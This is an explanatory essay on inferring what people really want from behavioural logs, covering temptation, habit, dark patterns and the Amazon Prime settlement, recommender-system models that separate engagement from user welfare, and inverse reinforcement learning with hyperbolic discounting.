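Phone Dashboard records app use every five seconds, but its records look the same whether someone opened an app out of temptation, out of habit or because they had been looking forward to it. Habit can become visible after an interruption. If someone's use stays low for weeks after their phone breaks and climbs back slowly, a constant liking for the app is a poor explanation. But as Allcott and colleagues note in the brief, habit formation alone doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since they may be learning to get more out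 of an app.

The limits themselves are a better record of temptation. They would have cut people's earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people pressed "snooze". Some of them may have had a good reason, such as a message to answer, so a snooze alone does not prove a lapse. A two-minute delay before an extension helps because people are then deciding about the near future rather than the present. If temptation fades quickly, their decision should be closer to their plan. Researchers could also use a log to find people who asked for more time and then did not use it, which would be fairly good evidence that the wish was a passing one.

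Even plans stated in a survey need some correction, because a small part of the difference between what people say they will do and what they do is bad forecasting. Control participants repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day on average, although the researchers had just reminded them of their recent totals.

### Stale popcorn

Economists define a habit as use that makes future use more attractive. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) gave people stale popcorn to test a narrower kind of habit, one triggered by cues.

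The researchers recruited 98 people at a campus cinema, supposedly to rate film trailers, and gave each a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Afterwards they weighed what was left and asked people how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. In a second experiment, 89 people ate at the cinema, some with their usual hand and some with the other hand, because using the other hand makes it harder to eat automatically.

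The table shows how much less people ate when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh, in percentage points of a full box. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, first experiment | 30 | 20 | 10* |
| Meeting room, first experiment | 11* | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12* | 1* | −9* |
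| Cinema, other hand | 0* | 6 | 13* |

At the cinema in the first experiment, people who rarely ate popcorn there left most of the stale popcorn, while habitual eaters ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, habitual eaters ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. They disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, and liked the fresh popcorn no more.

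Neal and colleagues conclude that habitual eaters at the cinema ate equal amounts of fresh and stale popcorn, which is a little stronger than the data allow. The 10-point difference in the first row has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 23 points less stale popcorn and 4 points more. The columns also show points on a fitted line, where "strong" means one standard deviation above the average, so each rests on fewer people than the sample sizes suggest. Both experiments support the more cautious conclusion that freshness mattered less to people with strong habits when the usual cue was present and they could eat in the usual way.

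In a cinema's sales records, the habitual eaters would look like the people who like popcorn most, and a model that inferred liking from consumption would overestimate how much they enjoyed it. Context columns can reveal the cue for a habit, as when someone opens an app in every lift. But the platform also needs to know when the feed is poor to see that the visits no longer depend on what the feed offers. Neal and colleagues knew their popcorn was bad because they had aged it for a week and asked people what they thought of it. A platform that judges quality by engagement would see the usual visits and conclude that the feed had been fine.

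The popcorn experiments come closer to showing a lapse than most cases of habit do, because people ate something they said they disliked. But the researchers did not ask whether they minded having eaten it.

### Buttons that mislead

Deceptive design is easier to test than temptation or habit, because an experimenter can show different screens to different people and count what they press. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments on American adults. In the first, the researchers offered survey participants an identity-theft protection service. Participants believed their own money was at stake (University of Chicago Law School, *Dark Patterns*), but nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained the set-up afterwards.

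One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mildly manipulative version, in which the accept button was marked as recommended and declining took extra steps. A third group saw an aggressive version, in which people had to get through more screens before declining and the final question was confusingly worded. Acceptance was 11.3% in the first group, 25.8% in the second and 41.9% in the third.

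These rates allow a rough estimate of how many acceptances the manipulative designs caused. If everyone who would accept the plain offer would also accept the manipulative ones, the mild design caused 14.5 of every 25.8 acceptances, or 56%, and the aggressive design caused 73%. A company could make the same calculation from its own data if it assigned the screens at random and recorded which one each customer saw. It still could not tell which customers accepted only because of the design, and some of those customers may have been glad of the service.

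The aggressive version made participants angry, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash, so complaints would reveal only part of the problem. In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to decline worked particularly well, while loaded wording and false claims of scarcity were less effective.

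How often such designs affect real purchase records depends on how common they are. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, sent an automated browser through about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns, on roughly one site in nine. Their method analysed only text, so it missed tricks that relied on colour or layout. In 2024 an international network of consumer protection agencies examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and reported that about 76% used at least one dark pattern. The two figures can't be used to measure growth, because the agencies looked only at subscription sellers and counted different things. A 2020 study by Di Geronimo and colleagues found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, but it used a broad definition, counting any design that seemed to benefit the system more than the user.

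In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over such sign-ups on a much larger scale, for its paid membership, Prime. The complaint alleged that the option to buy without joining was hard to find at checkout, and that some buttons completed a purchase without making clear that they also started a recurring subscription. To cancel online, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The agency estimated that 35 million customers had been affected.

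An accidental membership and an intended one begin with the same event in Amazon's records. Difficult cancellation then makes the accidental one look more satisfactory, because each month a member fails to leave counts as retention. The parties still used the log to help decide whom to repay. Customers qualified for an automatic refund if they had joined through one of the disputed screens and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period. Others, who had used fewer than ten, could file a claim saying that they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel.

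The rule combines the screen a customer saw with what the customer did afterwards, both of which companies ordinarily store. It will wrongly flag some people who join deliberately and forget to use the service, and miss some who join by accident, notice the free delivery and order more because of it. Where the data are less informative, the claims process adds the customer's own account. This seems a more promising way to find unintended actions than anything available for temptation, because people tend not to use a subscription they didn't want, whereas they watch a tempting video to the end.

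### From an experiment to a platform's log

These percentages do not transfer directly to another company's data. The Quickflix customers waited for discs to arrive by post, and the social media trial took place before short videos spread to nearly every large platform. The trial's participants were adults with an average age of 34, so it offers no direct evidence about teenagers. Experiments with dark patterns measure the response to one particular offer. People who would accept a dubious identity-theft protection service from a stranger may be more or less careful with a shop they use every week.

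A platform's ranking model learns from logged behaviour and changes what people see next, which an experiment with a fixed box of popcorn cannot reproduce. If the model learns from late-night lapses to show more tempting videos, the share of unintended viewing may grow even if nobody designed the feed to mislead.

Even knowing the platform's exact average share of unintended viewing would not be enough to correct a ranking. Suppose two videos each receive 100 minutes of viewing, and 31% of that viewing is unintended overall. If the share is 31% for both, each has 69 intended minutes and they should rank equally. If it is 50% for the first and 12% for the second, the average is still 31%, but the first has 50 intended minutes and the second has 88, so the second should rank well above the first. The log and the average share are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which ranking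 is right.

A company could learn more by experimenting on its own service, for example by turning autoplay off for randomly chosen users. A fall in viewing would not prove that autoplay had been causing lapses, because removing an enjoyable feature also reduces use. To distinguish addictive features from enjoyable ones, Allcott and colleagues propose in their 2026 brief that a feature is addictive if users would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. To apply this test to autoplay, a company could ask people on Sunday whether they want it on for the coming week, and store their answers with the log of what they watch. The distinction already matters legally. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

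## Mathematical models of feeds: what engagement hides and what a second signal reveals

The experiments measured how far people's behaviour departs from their intentions on average, but a platform also needs to know which of its content is responsible. Mathematical models help researchers work out when engagement data are enough to identify that content, and what other data to add when they aren't. Much of this work builds on a model that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan set out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They imagine a platform whose sole aim is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay.

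They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, assuming the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well in both cases, and so would a volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank someone's feed using the same data.

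### A session in two phases

The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 2 is forward-looking and decides whether to open the app. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the names from psychology but use them only in this sense. They count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which anyone persuaded by Infante and colleagues' critique of the idea of an inner rational agent will reject. The mathematics still applies to anyone who, for whatever reason, wants to leave the app sooner than they do.

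While system 2 is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Taking an item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. After each item, system 2 still wants the next one with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items in that session are worth nothing to it. Separately, each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, in which case the person takes the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

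A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 prefers to stay. The person sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Each item gives a net benefit of *v* − *W*.

In the second phase, system 2 would like to leave but has to wait until system 1 loses interest. That means one extra item with probability *p*, another with probability *p*², and so on, or *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives the expected utility *S* and the expected session length *T*:

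$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

The table sets *W* = 1 and *v* = 2.

| *q* | *p* | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
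| 18/19 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but the person gets nineteen times as much out of one as the other. A platform that began at the first row and tried out new content would see the average rise from 10 to 19 whichever of the two it reached. It could not tell from the average whether the new videos were more interesting or more compulsive.

Suppose the platform keeps choosing more compulsive items. Once *p* passes 10/11, the unwanted part of the session does the person more harm than the wanted part does good, and they quit. Just before that, sessions average 20 items, the longest they will ever be, and the user's utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement gives the user no benefit. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user went "cold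 turkey", and session lengths would give no warning.

A platform could also look at how session lengths are distributed, not just at their average. If the model is right, this would distinguish the two nineteen-item cases. Single-item sessions make up 1 in 100 sessions when *p* and *q* are both 0.9, but 1 in 19 when *p* is 0 and *q* is 18/19. It doesn't work in general, though, because a session's length is the sum of two random counts, one governed by *q* and one by *p*, and swapping the two probabilities leaves the distribution of the sum unchanged. When *v* = 6, a user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5 has sessions that average 11 items and a utility of 49. A user with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 has the same distribution of session lengths but a utility of 1, so a platform couldn't tell the two users apart from session lengths alone, however many it recorded.

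### Long sessions are not always bad

A considerate platform doesn't necessarily need to make its content less moreish or its sessions shorter, because things that appeal to system 1 are often more enjoyable to system 2 as well. Suppose that *q* is still 0.9 but each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. As *p* increases, utility first rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when *p* is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. Beyond that point engagement keeps rising but utility falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.95 and sessions average nearly 30 items.

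Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, tried a design that treats long sessions as harmful. They paired two modules, one rewarded when a user accepts a recommendation, the other rewarded when the user stays away and penalised when use is prolonged. The users were simulated, each with a habitual and a planning part. When the recommender only maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up in addictive patterns. When the two modules worked separately, addiction fell, but many users eventually left altogether. Training the modules together produced more balanced use.

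The result depends on how Livella and colleagues built their simulated world, in which prolonged use leads to bad after-effects. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a module that penalises length treats the person with a utility of 19 the same as the person with a utility of 1.

Engagement can mislead even when system 1 plays no part. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. A good set of short videos might have *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, which gives 5 items and a utility of 10. A padded series might have *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.95, which gives 20 items and a utility of 4. The person deliberately watches all 20 because the series contains the answer. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds interest longer while having lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally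 valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, found a large gap even when users never lapse and always pick the option they value most, including leaving. The platform in their model shows two items at a time. Everyone moderately likes popular items, while a small fraction of people love niche items and the rest mildly dislike them.

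Besbes and colleagues measure engagement by whether the user picks something, which doesn't capture how much they like it. If popular items have an average value of 1, a user shown two of them picks one about 84% of the time. Learning that someone loves niche films can therefore add little to engagement, even if it adds a lot to their enjoyment. When niche fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. If a platform gives each round 99% of the weight of the one before, a policy that starts with one item of each kind and adapts to the user's picks lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%.

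So a divergence between engagement and satisfaction is not by itself evidence of lapses, because the platform may never have offered people what they would have liked best. That problem calls for more varied recommendations, whereas a moreish feed calls for a way to detect when the person wanted to stop.

### What a little extra data can do

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several modest additions to the log. A platform could ask a small sample of users how worthwhile a session was and compare the answers with its length. In the nineteen-item case with *p* = 0, each extra item adds 1 to utility, so people report that long sessions were better than short ones. In the case with *p* = *q* = 0.9, a session of *t* items contains on average (*t* + 1)/2 that system 2 wanted. Its utility is therefore

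$$2 \times \frac{t+1}{2} - t = 1$$

whatever the value of *t*. Someone who stays for fifty items comes away no happier than someone who stays for five. The survey doesn't have to be large, because its job is only to show which kind of content the platform has, after which the plentiful engagement data become usable again.

Another approach is to ask people how long they wanted to stay. If they wanted 10 items and saw 19, the 9 extra items give *p*/(1 − *p*) = 9, so *p* = 0.9. This measure is useful, but it would make a poor target because a platform can reduce unwanted use to zero by driving everyone away.

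A platform can also learn something without asking anyone, by inserting breaks into the feed and measuring whether sessions get shorter or longer. In the model, a break is an item that has little value, hardly tempts system 1, and does nothing to satisfy the person's wish for content. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a break with *p* = 0, *v* = 0 and *q* = 1. Mixing content averages its parameters, so the moreish feed's *p* drops from 0.9 to 0.81. Its average session shortens from 19 items to about 15, and utility rises from 1 to about 4.6. In the feed with *p* = 0, the average session lengthens slightly, from 19 items to about 21 counting the breaks, and utility falls from 19 to about 17.

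This works only if the designer is right about what a break does. If people leave because breaks irritate them, a feed they were enjoying will look moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about the feature and can't come from the data alone.

Their model also leaves out anything that carries over between sessions, such as the habits that Allcott and colleagues measured. In the model, items are alike on average, users don't change, and system 2 has a roughly accurate estimate of what a visit will be worth.

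### Using the time until the next visit

Someone who can't put the phone down during one session can still decide days later whether to start another. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues therefore try to infer utility from when people return, ignoring how long they stayed. They also wanted a model in which people stop visiting less abruptly than in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a user visits as long as visits are worthwhile and then never returns.

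They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. The events here are visits. The rate at which a user is likely to arrive at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \left[ a_i \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t_i)} + b_i \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t_i)} \right]$$

Here μ is a background rate and the sum runs over past visits. Visit *i* directly triggers *a<sub>i</sub>* further visits on average through impulse and *b<sub>i</sub>* through utility. The effect of impulse fades at rate β₁ and the effect of utility at the slower rate β₂.

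Suppose time is in days, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. After an evening of gossip clips, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1. After an evening of skiing lessons, the values are the other way round. Each evening leads to half an extra visit on average, so a count of return visits rates them equally. The timing is different:

| Time since the session | Added arrival rate per day, gossip | Added arrival rate per day, skiing |
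|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| About 11 hours | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Two days | 0.014 | 0.054 |

The gossip brings people back within hours, and the lessons bring them back later in the week. If these two effects fade at different rates, only one pair of fading curves adds up to a given total, so a statistician with data on enough visits can separate them.

To turn this into recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues describe each item by a list of known features. Each user has two unknown lists of weights on those features, one for moreishness and one for utility, and the session's average features determine *a* and *b*. They prove that the model is identifiable, meaning that no two parameter settings produce the same pattern of visits. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, therefore approaches the true parameter values as data accumulate.

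The proof requires that the two rates differ and that the sessions together cover every feature. It also requires at least one stretch of time during which the feed would show the user the same items whenever they arrived. Finally, what the feed shows must not depend on when the user visited before. This last condition is awkward because a feed violates it by showing its most tempting videos to someone who has been away for a week.

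Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user choosing among 1,000 items. The estimates of the user's preferences improved with more sessions. They became very poor when the two rates were equal, as the theory predicts, and recovered as the gap between the rates widened. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest score possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of moreishness and utility, which stood in for engagement, achieved little more than half that score once moreishness and utility were even slightly opposed.

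This approach may require a lot of data. In the test that varied the rates, the simulated user supplied 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which works to the extent that those people also want the same things.

If all the conditions hold and the data are plentiful, the method recovers a fast component and a slow one. It assumes that the slow one is utility, and any conclusion about utility depends on that assumption. Agarwal and colleagues justify it by arguing that the pull of merely moreish content soon wears off because people get bored with it.

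Habits don't obviously wear off like that. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the effect of past use lasted for weeks, and if temptation built the habit, the method will count the habit as utility. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists compulsion and a lack of alternatives as further reasons why people return to a service that doesn't satisfy them. A platform relying on return times could promote its most habit-forming content and record the result as an improvement in welfare.

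Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model long-term addiction or test the method on real users. They expect it to be a better guide than engagement on average, even if its assumptions are only roughly right, because earlier studies found that utility and retention go together. Only trials on real platforms can settle whether return visits track welfare.

### Comparing choices with ratings

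Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which items people choose instead of how long they stay. Each item has two values for each person: enrichment, which is what the person truly wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. Enrichment needn't mean anything improving. It could be relaxation, if that is what the person is after. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two values, and their ratings depend on another weighted average. Writing *u* for enrichment and *m* for temptation,

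$$C = \lambda_C\, u + (1-\lambda_C)\, m, \qquad F = \lambda_F\, u + (1-\lambda_F)\, m$$

where *C* is the choice score and *F* is the feedback score behind the rating. The key assumption is that λ<sub>F</sub> is greater than λ<sub>C</sub>, so enrichment counts for more when people rate something than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues reason that rating usually involves some reflection, whereas choosing is often impulsive.

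Take a video with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9. If enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in choices and 0.8 in ratings, the scores are

$$C = 0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 9 = 6.6, \qquad F = 0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 9 = 4.2$$

Someone who knows both scores and both weights can solve for enrichment and temptation. Multiplying the second equation by 3 and subtracting the first removes temptation and leaves 2*u* = 6, so enrichment is 3 and temptation is 9. Neither score is enough alone, because a choice score of 6.6 could also come from a video with 6.6 of both enrichment and temptation.

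The answer is sensitive to the weights. Suppose the scores are still 6.6 and 4.2, but enrichment's true weight in this person's ratings is only 0.6. The same arithmetic then gives an enrichment of −0.6 and a temptation of 11.4, so a video that seemed mildly worthwhile is worse than nothing. The closer enrichment's weights in the two scores are, the more a small error in either score matters, and if they are equal there is no solution.

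The two scores for one person and one video are not enough to determine the correct weights. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with the model's other unknowns, using many people's choices and ratings. To do this, they add assumptions, such as that each item has a level of enrichment and a level of temptation common to all users, and that individual differences from these levels average out across people.

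### Why not recommend only the enriching things?

Even if a platform knows which items are enriching, filling the screen with them would fail. Anwar and colleagues explain why with a story about one of themselves, who joined Netflix when it still mailed DVDs and ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours. The author returned the disc unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight.

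A recommendation helps only if the person takes it, and the person can always do something else. The platform should therefore rank each item by the enrichment it can expect the person to end up with:

$$P(\text{chosen}) \times u_{\text{item}} + \left(1 - P(\text{chosen})\right) \times u_{\text{alternative}}$$

Anwar and colleagues prove that picking the item with the highest value in each round is the best long-run strategy if the platform knows everything except which alternative the person has available at that moment.

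The table shows three videos for a person whose choices give enrichment a weight of 0.4. The choice scores of the alternatives follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The last two columns show the expected enrichment when the alternative is something like online gambling (enrichment 1) and when it is studying for an exam (enrichment 8).

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Chance of being chosen | Alternative worth 1 | Alternative worth 8 |
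|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 34% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 79% | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Silly clip | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 79% | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The popular science show is the best recommendation for the person who might otherwise gamble, because they will usually choose the casino over the documentary. The student should get the documentary, mainly because it will probably not interest them and they will go back to work. Recommending the science show to the student would leave them worse off than recommending nothing.

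Adding another option to the screen can do a lot of harm when people face temptation, though it can't hurt otherwise, since they can ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they extend their model to menus of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of catching system 1's attention, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will catch it.

### Testing the method on MovieLens

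Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past behaviour. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, because it at least kept people away from the worse alternatives.

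They then used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. It doesn't record what the site recommended or what people passed over, so they had to simulate both. They sampled people and films, treated each sampled rating as one viewing by that person, and counted films outside the sample as alternatives. They ordered these viewings by time stamp and generated the recommendations that a system based on earlier ratings would have made. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect no temptation, since people visit the site largely to rate films.

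They used this to estimate how tempting each film was to each person. They then let the simulated people choose films for 50 rounds under three recommenders. Their own recommender delivered more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

This test used real ratings but simulated choices. Each person's picks, and how much good those picks did them, came from the estimated model, so the recommender's assumptions about people were correct by construction. The test is reasonable evidence that the method can handle the pattern of tastes in a real film catalogue, but it doesn't show whether actual people choose by temptation and rate by enrichment.

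Ratings may not reflect what people want. A viewer might give five stars to a documentary about glaciers because she thinks it deserves them, and three to a comedy that was exactly what she wanted that night. Her ratings would then measure her aspirations, and the method would misclassify her comedies as temptations. Ratings can also be impulsive, as when someone taps "like" before a clip is over. If impulse affects ratings more than choices, the gap between the weights changes sign. A platform that kept assuming otherwise would demote what people want and promote what they give in to.

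The method also needs an estimate of how enriching people's alternatives are. Anwar and colleagues think short surveys could supply it. They say the method suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people pick from a menu, better than social feeds, where recommending an item almost guarantees that the user will consume it. That excludes much of the forty minutes in the bread-making, football and skateboard session, where each video started on its own.

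### Letting users steer

In the models so far, the platform has to work out what people want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what users themselves would have to do to teach an engagement-driven feed what they want. In this model, unlike the earlier ones, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the engagement lasts.

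One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Once they press play, the service keeps choosing songs until they stop it. Suppose that a run of the singer's songs lasts 10 tracks on average and a run of calm music lasts 4. If the person always presses play, the service gets more tracks played by offering the singer, even if it correctly predicts that they would prefer calm music. To be offered calm music instead, they have to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that offering the singer yields fewer than 4 tracks on average.

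Refusing leaves the person in the example with silence, which is worse than the singer. How much refusing is necessary also depends on other people, because the service starts each new session with a guess based on what its users generally want. Occasional refusals will suffice if enough users want calm music at work, but if most are happy with the singer, the person has to either refuse outright or go along.

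Let *r*<sub>calm</sub> and *r*<sub>singer</sub> be the rewards from accepting each kind of offer, and let γ be the weight the person gives to the next offer relative to the present one. Going along brings *r*<sub>singer</sub> every time, which is worth *r*<sub>singer</sub>/(1 − γ) in total. Refusing brings nothing now and calm music from the next offer onwards, which is worth γ*r*<sub>calm</sub>/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is greater than *r*<sub>singer</sub>/*r*<sub>calm</sub>. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of offers ahead that the person takes into account:

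$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

With rewards of 10 and 8, the person has to look more than 5 offers ahead to turn the singer down. Someone less patient will accept the singer every time and lose 2 units of reward on each offer throughout the session. A more patient person gives up a fixed amount of reward at the start and then gets what they wanted.

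Shirali then adds a button that has no benefit in itself and costs a little effort to press, but which the service can observe. Pressing it tells the service what kind of session this is, so the person no longer has to give up all of the singer's songs to make the point. With an effort cost of *c* and a ratio *k* between the two average run lengths (4/10 here), the necessary horizon becomes

$$\frac{r_{\text{calm}} - (k\, r_{\text{singer}} - c)}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

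The formula applies if the cost is small enough, and the table uses *c* = 0.5 and a reward of 10 for calm music.

| Reward from the singer | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 13.4 |

Content that is nearly as good as what the person wanted is the hardest to get rid of, though less is at stake on each offer. The button helps most in those cases, but it only works if the person also refuses some of the offers. If the person pressed it but still accepted the singer every time, a service that maximises engagement would register the preference and keep offering the singer as before.

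Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot in an affirming mode might keep users talking longer while delaying their progress, and a user who wanted something more demanding would have to turn down pleasant conversations to get it.

All of this depends on system 2 controlling the decision to engage. If a person opens the app in a lift before thinking about it, or the next video starts on its own, they have no chance to refuse. The log records each of these as an acceptance, so the feed starts treating the tempting content as welcome. Patience would make no difference here. A button might still help, but only if the person remembered to press it and the platform gave it weight.

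The theory also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the platform responds in the way that is best for itself. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) partly checks how TikTok responds. The researchers copied an account with an established interest in cooking onto several devices. In one run, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for one that skipped them, and 4.75% for one that explicitly signalled a lack of interest. The last figure was about the same as for an account with no personalisation.

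That fits Shirali's claim that an explicit signal is worth having. But for cooking and fitness, skipping worked as well as the explicit signal in two of five runs, and for sports betting in one of five. The devices also followed fixed instructions, so the audit doesn't show whether a tired person would keep signalling for long enough.

Many people try to steer their recommendations, as Ghori and colleagues found in their interviews. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers built a music player and varied what participants knew about its algorithm and how much their actions affected later recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said afterwards that in everyday life they adapt their behaviour to influence recommendations. Some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it. If a listener skips a favourite song to keep the playlist varied,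 the log records the same skip as it would if they hated the song.

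## Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Each model of a feed covers one kind of app and one kind of temptation, but inverse reinforcement learning can in principle work on any record of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, such as a point for winning at chess, and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked the inverse question of which reward would explain a given behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried, such as a much lower Danish tax on new cars.

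Unlike behavioural cloning, a method that recovered a person's goals could leave their lapses out, but to do this it needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is that people choose nearly optimally, with random noise:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing well from then on. When α is 0, the person picks at random, and as α grows, they pick the best action more reliably.

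If the person keeps watching on 70 evenings out of 100, the formula with α = 1 implies that staying is worth ln(70/30) = 0.85 more to them than leaving. If they stay on 95 evenings, the figure rises to 2.94, so more frequent lapses increase the inferred preference for staying.

Economists usually interpret the noise differently and treat none of the choices in the log as lapses. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that the person always chooses the best action but knows things the analyst can't see, such as whether tomorrow's early meeting is off.

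### How discounting reverses a choice

Many systematic departures from good planning involve time. People often prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100. Psychologists and economists explain this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of a reward *d* steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger *k* means more impatience.

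Suppose that *k* = 1 and that someone is walking towards a donut shop, with a vegetarian café three steps beyond it. A donut gives +10 on arrival and −6 one step later, when the person feels ill. The café gives +2 on arrival and +6 a step later. With the donut shop ten steps away, the two options are worth

$$\text{donut: } \frac{10}{11} - \frac{6}{12} = 0.41, \qquad \text{café: } \frac{2}{14} + \frac{6}{15} = 0.54$$

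so the person plans to eat at the café. The table follows them along the road.

| Steps to donut shop | Steps to café | Value of donut | Value of café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 3 | 7.00 | 1.70 |

The preference switches four steps from the shop, and at the door the new preference is strong. This happens even though neither the donut nor the café has changed and the calculation has no noise.

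The switch could not happen under exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward *d* steps away by γ<sup>*d*</sup>. Each step forward multiplies the value of both options by 1/γ, so the more valuable option stays more valuable. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) notes that no other form of discounting has this property. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning nevertheless assumes exponential discounting.

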